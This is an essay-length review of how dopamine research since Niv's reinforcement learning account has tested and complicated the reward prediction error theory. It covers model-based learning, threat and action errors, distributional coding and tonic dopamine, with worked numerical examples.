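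This account also explains the odd finding that rats form habits more slowly on ratio schedules than on interval schedules. On an interval schedule, a press earns food only once a certain time has passed, so many rates of pressing earn about the same amount. The model-free system can therefore learn about other rates from experience at one rate. On a ratio schedule, food depends on the number of presses, so each rate earns a different amount, and the same number of sessions gives the model-free system less useful experience.

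Bernard Balleine's laboratory linked planning in rats to the dorsomedial striatum and part of the frontal cortex, and habits to the dorsolateral striatum. The model-free actor would then occupy only part of the dorsal striatum. How the brain compares the two systems' uncertainty was much less clear. Niv thought that the phasic dopamine error signal trains the model-free system and that goal-directed learning "may be relatively dopamine-independent", partly because animals can learn to choose correctly without dopamine.

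### Does dopamine teach the model too?

Experiments with people soon complicated that division. Wunderlich, Smittenaar and Dolan (2012), in *Dopamine Enhances Model-Based over Model-Free Choice Behavior*, used a two-stage task in which each first-stage option usually leads to one second stage but occasionally to the other. After a win at the less likely second stage, a model-free learner repeats its first choice, while a model-based learner changes it because the other option is more likely to lead back to the stage where it won. People who took L-DOPA, which raises dopamine, made more model-based choices. Similarly, *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* reports that patients with Parkinson's disease were worse at model-based learning when off their medication, and that dopamine drugs restored it.

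These drugs act for hours throughout the brain, so they may improve planning without changing any teaching signal. The systems may also work together. Deserno, Moran and colleagues (2021), in *Dopamine enhances model-free credit assignment through boosting of retrospective model-based inference*, found that L-DOPA helped people use their knowledge of the task to decide which past choice to credit.

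Recordings in rats during a procedure called sensory preconditioning gave more direct evidence. A rat first experiences two neutral cues, A and then B, with no reward. B is later paired with food. When A is presented again, the rat looks for food, although food has never followed A. Langdon and colleagues report that dopamine neurons also respond to A. Simple TD learning can't explain this, because B had no value yet when it followed A, and A was absent when B gained its value.

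The rats probably worked out A's value during the final test. Switching off the orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal region involved in planning, during that test abolished the response to A but not the response to B. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that A gained value earlier, during the training with food, because B brought A to mind.

This much is compatible with a dopamine signal that is only about value. *Updating dopamine reward signals* points out that knowledge of the world can improve the reward prediction, and so change the error, even if dopamine plays no part in acquiring that knowledge. The more radical possibility is that dopamine also signals errors about events that have no value, and helps build the model of the world. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need to study learning before any reward is involved.

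Niv and others did this in a 2017 experiment that combined sensory preconditioning with blocking. Rats learned that cue A led to cue X, and then experienced A and a new cue, C, together, followed by X. Because A already predicted X, they would normally have learned nothing about C. Briefly stimulating dopamine neurons as X began restored the learning, so once X had been paired with food, the rats went to the food port in response to C. Langdon and colleagues add that silencing dopamine neurons between two neutral cues weakened the link between the cues.

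In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020), Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues, again including Niv, tested whether the stimulation had simply made C valuable. They repeated the experiment and let the rats press levers to produce the cues. The rats pressed for X, which had been paired with food, but not for C. In another experiment, rats heard A followed by B, with stimulation at B. If stimulation added value to A, the rats should have responded to it more. Instead, they no longer responded more to A than to a control cue, which also happens when rats get 48 pairings rather than the usual 12. Sharpe and colleagues conclude that the stimulation sped up learning so much that the rats came to treat "B after A" as a different event from B alone.

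A further experiment makes it less likely that this result came from the stimulation disrupting learning. Tone A led to food only when a light came before it, and tone B only when no light did. Rats stimulated after the light learned these rules faster, but after 280 such trials they did not press more for the light than unstimulated rats did. Each group had only six rats, so a small effect on value could have gone unnoticed. Sharpe and colleagues also found that rats would work to stimulate the neurons directly, and they cite evidence that a cue can gain value when repeatedly paired with stimulation alone. Their title is therefore broader than their results, which apply to brief bursts that accompany an external event.

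Artificial bursts can show what dopamine can do, but natural bursts might do something else. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine while rats experienced pairs of neutral cues, A then B and C then D. At first, all four cues raised dopamine in both the nucleus accumbens and the dorsomedial striatum. The responses shrank with repetition, and faster for the predicted cues, B and D. When the researchers reversed the order in five other rats, the response to B and D returned at once. When they swapped the partners in six more rats, so that D followed A, the accumbens response grew again. The rats had evidently learned which cue to expect next, and their dopamine responses reflected this.

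The results of the final test were less clear. Control rats looked for food more after A than after C, but their dopamine responses to the two cues were similar. Switching off the orbitofrontal cortex still reduced the dopamine response to A in the accumbens. Evidence from another laboratory supports a role for dopamine in this kind of learning. In *Dopamine D1 and D2 Receptors Are Important for Learning About Neutral-Valence Relationships*, Roughley, Marcus and Killcross (2021) found that blocking dopamine receptors before the neutral pairings weakened what rats learned from them.

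In *What is dopamine doing in model-based reinforcement learning?*, Akam and Walton (2021) consider two explanations for dopamine's involvement in model-based learning. In the first, dopamine trains a successor representation, a table of how often the animal can expect to visit each state from a given starting state, with later visits counting for less. If B comes one step after A and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the table's entry for B, starting from A, is 0.9. Once the animal finds that B is worth 1, it can multiply 0.9 by 1 to get the value of A, without further experience of A. The second explanation needs only two signals that researchers already knew about, reward prediction errors and bursts in response to unexpected events.

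Surprise can explain much of the evidence, including Costa's results. B is surprising when it appears in the wrong place, and a burst of surprise might promote learning about whatever has just happened. If dopamine signaled an error about the cue itself, it might also dip when an expected neutral cue fails to appear, but Costa and colleagues did not test this, and they say their hypothesis doesn't require errors in both directions. There is good evidence that dopamine helps build the model, but much weaker evidence that it carries a separate error about each feature of the world.

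Langdon and colleagues give a reason for such separate errors. If dopamine combined every surprise into one number and that number trained values, an animal might come to prefer poor food on ever-changing plates to good food on ordinary ones. A burst could instead simply increase learning in other regions, which would supply the details, but that wouldn't explain why dopamine neurons pause when an expected reward is missing. They end by admitting that dopamine signals "may not be as simple as we once hoped they were". Niv had been moving in this direction for some time. *Reinforcement Learning with Marr*, which she wrote with Angela Langdon in 2016, emphasized the questions still open at each of Marr's three levels.

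### Why extinguished responses return

Niv already acknowledged in her original review that TD learning fails on one of the simplest experiments in psychology. If a tone stops predicting food, an animal gradually stops responding to it. This is called extinction. In TD learning, with a learning rate of 0.5, the tone's value falls from 1 to 0.5, then 0.25, and so on towards zero. But if the animal hears the tone after a rest, it often responds again. Nothing has raised the tone's value, so a theory that treats extinction as unlearning can't explain the recovery.

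Cues that predict the absence of an expected reward cause a similar problem. If such a cue has a value of −1 and then appears alone, and no reward follows, the prediction error is 0 − (−1) = +1. Repeating this should bring the cue's value back to zero, but animals continue to treat it as a sign that no reward will come.

Niv points to a model by Redish and colleagues (2007) in which a run of negative prediction errors leads the learner to infer that it is in a new state. It learns a value for the new state and keeps the old state's value, which it can use again if it later infers that it is back in the original state. Langdon and colleagues note that inferring hidden states doesn't make a learner fully model-based, since it can still attach stored values to them. But much of the explanation then depends on how the animal divides its experience into states, which the TD equation takes as given.

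### Learning without values

An actor can also learn without a critic. Suppose a rat chooses each of two levers half the time and earns a reward of 1 from the left one. With a learning rate of 0.1, a simple policy-gradient method raises the preference for the left lever by 0.1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05 and lowers that for the right lever by the same amount, without estimating the value of either. In *Value-free reinforcement learning* (2021), Daniel Bennett, Niv and Langdon argued that such methods explain several findings about behaviour and the brain more simply than learned values do.

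Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, looked for this kind of learning in mice. They tracked the animals' face and body movements as they learned that a reward followed a cue after a delay. Differences in the mice's early dopamine responses to reward were related to how their behaviour developed, but not to the growth of the cue response that might represent value. Artificially changing dopamine also had effects predicted by a model in which dopamine sets the learning rate for the policy, but not by value learning.

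The distinction matters because an error determines the direction of learning, while a learning rate only determines its speed. On Coddington's account, an extra burst of dopamine should make a mouse learn more from what it has just done, without making the cue more valuable. But a rate can't be negative, so it is hard to see how this account would explain Chang's finding that brief pauses in firing turn a cue into a signal of no reward. Other theorists replace model-free values with habits that grow from repetition alone. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) reports a dopamine signal that could train such habits.

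Niv departed most sharply from the language of her own review in Hayden and Niv (2021), *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*. Many neurons become more active when an option is worth more to the animal, and neuroeconomists had taken this as evidence that the brain computes values and compares them to make choices. Hayden and Niv argue that such correlations aren't enough to show this, and that the brain may learn policies directly.

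Some evidence counts against Hayden and Niv's argument. *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* reports that electrical stimulation of this region in monkeys changed their choices in ways consistent with a change in the options' values. The striatal signal that Campbell and colleagues manipulated also behaved as a value should. But that signal predicts reward for learning, which is the critic's role, and an animal could use it to train its actions without comparing the values of its options when it chooses. Hayden and Niv's argument is most persuasive against values as the basis of choice. If it also ruled out the critic's predictions, the TD error could not be calculated, because it depends on them.

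## Is dopamine a single signal about reward?

Niv writes that reinforcement learning models all use a single number to direct learning. In the brain, this would mean that all dopamine neurons send roughly the same signal to every region they reach. A painful event should then lower dopamine just as a missing reward does, since both are worse than the animal predicted.

The evidence Niv had did not fit this. Dopamine neurons paused when an expected reward failed to arrive, but they did not seem to signal errors in predicting pain. She called this an "extremely pressing" issue. The brain seemed to learn about punishments separately, and nobody knew how.

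### Air puffs and threats

Also in 2009, Masayuki Matsumoto and Okihide Hikosaka reported recordings from monkeys that had learned which images came before juice and which came before a puff of air to the face. Some dopamine neurons fired more at the juice images and less at the air-puff images, as a value signal should. But a larger number fired more at both. Neurons excited by the air-puff images tended to lie in the upper, outer part of the substantia nigra, while those inhibited by them lay lower and closer to the midline, some in the ventral tegmental area.

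Dopamine responses to punishment may be uncommon. Schultz (2010), in *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, reported that relatively few dopamine neurons fire after punishments and that many more respond to rewards or to physically striking events.

An air puff is unpleasant, but its sudden noise and touch also make it physically striking. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release precedes actively sought aversive stimuli in mice*, a puff to the face briefly raised dopamine in part of the ventral striatum and then lowered it. The researchers interpret the rise as a response to a striking event and the fall as a response to an unpleasant one. If they are right, the early rise could hide a slightly later negative signal.

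Bouchard, Boutin and colleagues (2026), in *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals*, tested whether the mixture differs across the brain. They measured dopamine in four regions at once in seven mice that had learned that a tone predicted water. On some trials they withheld the water, and on others they gave an air puff instead. Dopamine rose in all four regions after the puff, even though the mice treated it as bad and licked less at the next tone.

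Bouchard and colleagues modelled each region's response as a weighted sum of the event's physical intensity and the reward prediction error. Suppose a puff has an intensity of 1 and an error of −0.5, while an unexpected drop of water has an intensity of 0.2 and an error of +1. A region that weights intensity by 0.4 and error by 0.6 responds to the puff with 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and to the water with 0.08 + 0.6 = 0.68. A second region, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, responds to the puff with 0.7 and to the water with 0.36. The dorsal striatum and nucleus accumbens behaved more like the first region, and the prefrontal cortex more like the second. The amygdala's response also depended more on intensity.

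The model assumes that a puff is physically stronger than a drop of water, which is hard to check because the two sensations are so different. It also doesn't obviously explain why dopamine rose in the prefrontal cortex and amygdala when the water failed to come, since missing water has no physical intensity. Still, the experiment is a problem for the idea that dopamine is a single teaching signal. If the rise in dopamine after a puff simply increased the value of the tone, the mice should have licked more the next time.

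The departure from reward is clearer in the tail (the rearmost part) of the striatum. Greenstreet and colleagues describe work from other laboratories in which air puffs and loud sounds, but not rewards, raised dopamine there. Dopamine also surged when mice began to avoid something, and the surges shrank as the mice stopped avoiding it. These findings led to the proposal that the region receives a threat prediction error. The learning rule could be much the same as in Niv's account, with threat in place of reward. But a burst of dopamine would then signal something bad in the tail and usually something good in the nucleus accumbens, so a single number could not represent both.

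### Novelty and salience

Dopamine neurons also fire at new sights and sounds that predict nothing, which Niv had to explain. She thought that animals might expect reward from new things, especially in laboratories where most cues have led to food. If a strange light seems worth 0.3 because earlier lights were, its appearance causes an error of +0.3. If the animal then realises that this light means nothing, the light's value falls to 0 and the error is −0.3. A dip in firing often does follow straight after the burst at a new stimulus, consistent with this negative error.

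Sham Kakade and Peter Dayan had also suggested in 2002 that the brain adds a bonus for novelty to whatever reward it receives:

reward used for learning = actual reward + novelty bonus

The bonus would encourage an animal to explore. Niv cites a brain-imaging study in which Wittmann and colleagues (2008) found signs of such a bonus and found that it affected people's choices, even though novelty in the task was unrelated to reward.

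A rival interpretation is that dopamine signals salience, meaning how much an event stands out, whether it is good, bad or neutral. Munir Gunes Kutlu, Erin Calipari and colleagues argued for this in 2021 after measuring dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens while mice learned about rewards and foot shocks. The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine’s link to reward* reports that dopamine rose for both and that novel stimuli produced the highest levels.

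In 2022 Kutlu and colleagues connected novelty to latent inhibition: if an animal hears a tone many times with no consequence, it later learns more slowly that the tone predicts something. Basic TD learning does not account for this, because a familiar tone and a new one both start with a value of 0, and the rule would raise both at the same speed. Kutlu and colleagues found that dopamine responses to new, neutral cues faded as mice got used to them. Artificially changing dopamine during this stage could either improve or impair the mice's later learning about the cue.

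A novelty bonus can explain the fading response, but it does not so easily explain the later effect on learning, where dopamine seems instead to maintain the cue's salience. However, salience alone does not easily explain the direction of the signal. The absence of an expected reward is surprising and important to a thirsty animal, yet it lowered dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of Bouchard's mice. Chang's experiments with brief pauses also suggest that the dips matter. The evidence therefore favours a signal that combines salience with reward prediction error over one that carries only salience.

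### Errors about actions

Dopamine in the tail of the striatum may also teach an animal to repeat its past actions. Greenstreet and colleagues trained mice to poke their noses into a central port, listen to a burst of tones, and go to one side if the tones were mostly low and to the other if they were mostly high. Dopamine in the tail rose when the mice turned towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain. It rose very little at the reward and not detectably at the sound.

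The researchers interpret this as an action prediction error, the difference between the action the animal takes and how strongly that action was predicted in that situation. If a mouse turns left after 90% of low tones, a left turn after a low tone produces an error of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. If it hears an unfamiliar sound and is equally likely to turn either way, a left turn produces an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

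The recordings fit this pattern. The dopamine response shrank as the mice learned, even after the researchers allowed for changes in speed and turning angle. It was also smaller when a mouse had made the same choice after the same sound the time before. The response grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound. Giving a larger or smaller reward than usual made no significant difference. The signal was faint, though, and a regression on task events explained about 5% of its variation, compared with 31% in the ventral striatum.

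The researchers also stimulated dopamine release in the tail as mice chose. This did not bias the choice on that trial, but over a session the mice increasingly chose the side paired with stimulation. Stimulating at the time of the outcome had no such effect, and the mice did not seek out or avoid a place where they received stimulation.

A learner with only this error would be useless, because it would repeat whatever it already did, even random choices. In simulations, adding this error to an ordinary actor-critic made learning faster. Reward prediction errors first steered the model towards the right choices, and action prediction errors then made it keep repeating them. The same order seemed to hold in mice. Switching off neurons in the tail had little effect early in training, but had a consistent effect once a mouse was choosing correctly more than about 65% of the time.

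Niv's review attributes habits to stored values that are out of date. If action prediction errors train a habit instead, the habit records only what the animal usually does, and there is no value to update.

It is less clear how this signal fits with the threat signal. Greenstreet and colleagues found responses to threats in the same region of the same mice, but stimulating dopamine there did not make them avoid anything. They suggest that two genetically different groups of dopamine neurons may carry the two signals. They excluded eight mice whose recordings showed responses to reward, reasoning that the fibres had missed the tail, and set out to check the fibres' positions in six of them. The extent to which the region lacks reward responses therefore depends partly on where one draws its border.

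### A prediction error in pieces

Dopamine neurons also differ within a single region. In 2019 Ben Engelhard, Ilana Witten and colleagues recorded more than 300 dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, where the evidence for reward prediction errors is strongest. Mice ran down a virtual corridor with towers on either side, then had to turn towards the side with more towers. Many neurons responded to reward, but some also responded to the towers, and others to the mouse's movements or position. Neurons with similar responses tended to be near each other.

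Daw, who worked on the data, had assumed that an ordinary prediction error would explain them. He told The Transmitter that he changed his mind partly after watching videos of what the mice saw in the maze. In 2024 Rachel Lee, Daw and others published an account in which each neuron computes an error from only some features of the situation. Suppose a mouse predicts reward by adding one part based on the towers it has seen to another based on its position. Passing another tower raises the first part from 0.2 to 0.5 and leaves the second at 0.4. Without discounting, a neuron that receives only the tower part signals +0.3, and a neuron that receives only the position part signals 0. The two signals add up to +0.3, the same error a standard TD learner would compute.

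If all the neurons also receive information about reward, they will all respond to an unexpected reward, however much their activity differs beforehand. The recordings showed roughly this pattern. Joshua Dudman, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, objects in The Transmitter that the model matches the data only qualitatively. The model also gives modellers a lot of freedom, because they choose which features each neuron receives. Namboodiri makes much the same complaint about states in TD learning.

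What counts as a reward can also vary. The Transmitter describes experiments in which songbirds' dopamine neurons signalled errors in the birds' own singing, without any food or drink. When a potential mate responded to a male's song, his dopamine neurons stopped responding to water and to his singing, and responded to her call instead. A prediction error could still describe all of this, provided the predicted quantity changes with what the bird currently wants.

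### The range and timing of rewards

A standard TD learner predicts the average reward, so it gives the same value to a cue that always brings 5 drops of juice and to one that brings 0 or 10 with equal chance. In machine learning, programs that learn the whole distribution of possible rewards often do better than those that learn only its average. Will Dabney and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in 2020 that dopamine neurons do something similar by giving different weights to good and bad surprises.

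Suppose each of three neurons has its own prediction of a reward that is equally likely to be 0 or 10. Each prediction settles where the upward and downward corrections balance. For the first neuron in the table, this happens at 7.5, where the upward correction (0.3 × 2.5) equals the downward one (0.1 × 7.5).

| Weight on positive errors | Weight on negative errors | Prediction if reward is 0 or 10 | Prediction if reward is always 5 | Error if a reward of 6 then follows the 0-or-10 cue |
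|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 7.5 | 5 | −1.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 5 | 5 | +1 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 5 | +3.5 |

The spread between the predictions shows how variable the reward is, which can't be determined from any single neuron. The theory also predicts that the same reward will make some neurons fire more and others less, as in the last column.

Dabney and colleagues looked for this in recordings from mice given one of seven amounts of water at random. The neurons differed in how large a reward had to be before they fired above their resting rate. Those that gave more weight to positive errors needed a larger reward, as the theory predicts. This relationship is stronger evidence than the unequal weights, because firing can't fall far below the resting rate, which would make most neurons seem to underweight negative errors whatever they were computing.

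Dopamine neurons may also discount future rewards at different rates. Paul Masset and colleagues reported in 2025 that individual dopamine neurons in mice had different discount factors, and that a neuron's factor in one task was related to its factor in another. This suggests that the rate is a lasting property of the cell. An estimate for a whole population, such as Campbell and colleagues' 0.53 per second, would then not show how much individual neurons differ.

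Several discount factors let the brain separate how large a reward is from how far off it is. If γ is 0.9 per second, a reward of 1 in two seconds and a reward of 0.9 in one second are both worth 0.81 now, so a neuron with that discount factor responds to them identically. A second neuron with a γ of 0.5 responds differently to each, because it discounts the first reward to 0.25 and the second to 0.45.

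These findings change the theory less than the responses to threats do, because each neuron still computes a reward prediction error. The difference is that the brain gets a set of predictions instead of one average.

### Background dopamine and the pace of action

Niv makes a separate claim about tonic dopamine, the slowly changing background level. In most reinforcement learning models, the learner chooses what to do at fixed moments, but animals also choose how fast to do it. In a model Niv developed with Daw and Dayan, the learner chooses both an action and how long to spend on it. Acting quickly takes more effort, but acting slowly leaves less time to earn other rewards.

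Niv's example is a rat that has been earning four pellets a minute by pressing a lever. If it spends five seconds on the next press, it gives up the third of a pellet it would on average have earned in that time. Suppose the effort of a five-second press is equivalent to losing another third of a pellet, and that pressing in half the time doubles this loss. The total loss from effort and forgone pellets is then 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 of a pellet for a five-second press. It is 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6 for a 2.5-second press and 1/6 + 2/3 = 5/6 for a ten-second press, so five seconds is best.

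If the rat now earns 16 pellets a minute, it forgoes 4/3 of a pellet by taking five seconds, and the best choice becomes 2.5 seconds. The same reasoning applies to every action, because each second of delay loses the rat the same amount of food, whatever it is doing. An animal should therefore do everything faster when rewards are plentiful, or when hunger makes each pellet worth more.

Niv and her colleagues proposed that tonic dopamine in the striatum represents this average reward rate. The idea explains why amphetamine, which raises dopamine, speeds up behaviour, and why people with Parkinson's disease, who lose dopamine neurons, become slow. It also connects tonic dopamine to the brief bursts. If some dopamine from each burst leaks out and clears slowly, the tonic level will follow the average prediction error. In the worked example of the tone and the wait, the errors in each trial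 add up to 1, the same as the reward per trial, however much the animal has learned.

That calculation is correct only if negative errors count in full. In the earlier example of a reward that comes half the time, shallow dips left an average error of 0.2 at the outcome. Adding the 0.5 at the cue gives a total of 0.7, although the average reward is 0.5. Leakage alone would therefore make uncertain rewards seem more plentiful than they are.

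Arif Hamid and colleagues tested the proposal in 2016 in rats whose chances of reward changed over time. Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens rose and fell with the reward rate from minute to minute, and the rats started work sooner when rewards were frequent. This directly supports Niv's idea. But dopamine also changed from second to second with the reward the rats expected. Artificially raising it made them more likely to start work immediately, which suggests that motivation does not depend only on the slow level.

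In 2019 Ali Mohebi and colleagues, from the same laboratory, recorded both the firing of dopamine neurons and the release of dopamine. Release in the core of the nucleus accumbens again followed the reward rate, but the neurons in the ventral tegmental area did not fire faster when rewards were more frequent. Something in the accumbens itself may therefore control how much dopamine the fibres release. The result is consistent with Niv's link between reward rate and slow dopamine, at least in that region, but makes leakage from bursts a less likely explanation for the link.

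### Does fast dopamine control movement?

Experiments on the speed of individual movements do not test whether the slow level of dopamine tracks average reward, although reports often treat them as tests of dopamine and vigour in general. Liu and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine as mice pressed a weighted lever for water. ScienceBlog reports that dopamine often dipped slightly at the start of a movement, and that switching dopamine neurons on or off during a press changed neither its speed nor its strength. According to McGill University's *New evidence challenges understanding of Parkinson’s disease* (2025), dopamine instead provides the underlying support that makes movement possible. These results count against the idea that fast changes in dopamine control a movement in progress.

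Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine dynamics are dispensable for movement but promote reward responses*, separated the two more directly. They removed the protein RIM from dopamine neurons in mice, which severely reduced the dopamine released when the neurons fired but left a background level. The mice still moved normally. They could also learn which of two odours led to reward, but they responded to it less vigorously. Background dopamine was therefore enough for movement, while fast release still affected how hard the mice worked for reward. Their ability to learn is hard to explain with any theory in which dopamine bursts are the only way to learn about reward.

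Fast dopamine signals may affect when an animal moves even if they do not affect how it moves. In *What Makes Us Move?*, Hamilos describes a task in which mice timed their own movements. Dopamine activity built up over seconds and peaked just before the mice moved. Increasing this activity made them move earlier, and suppressing it made them move later. *A mechanism linking dopamine's roles in reinforcement, movement and motivation* reports that brief dopamine signals can also have a lasting effect on an animal's readiness to move. A burst could therefore change how vigorously an animal acts later without speeding up the action during which it occurs.

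If dopamine both teaches and motivates, the cells that receive it need some way to respond appropriately. Acetylcholine, another chemical messenger in the striatum, may provide one. Devitt's *Acetylcholine Decides Dopamine's Role* describes research in which Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that acetylcholine separates dopamine signals for learning from those for moving. The effect of a dopamine burst would then depend both on its size and on what else is happening in the striatum when it arrives.
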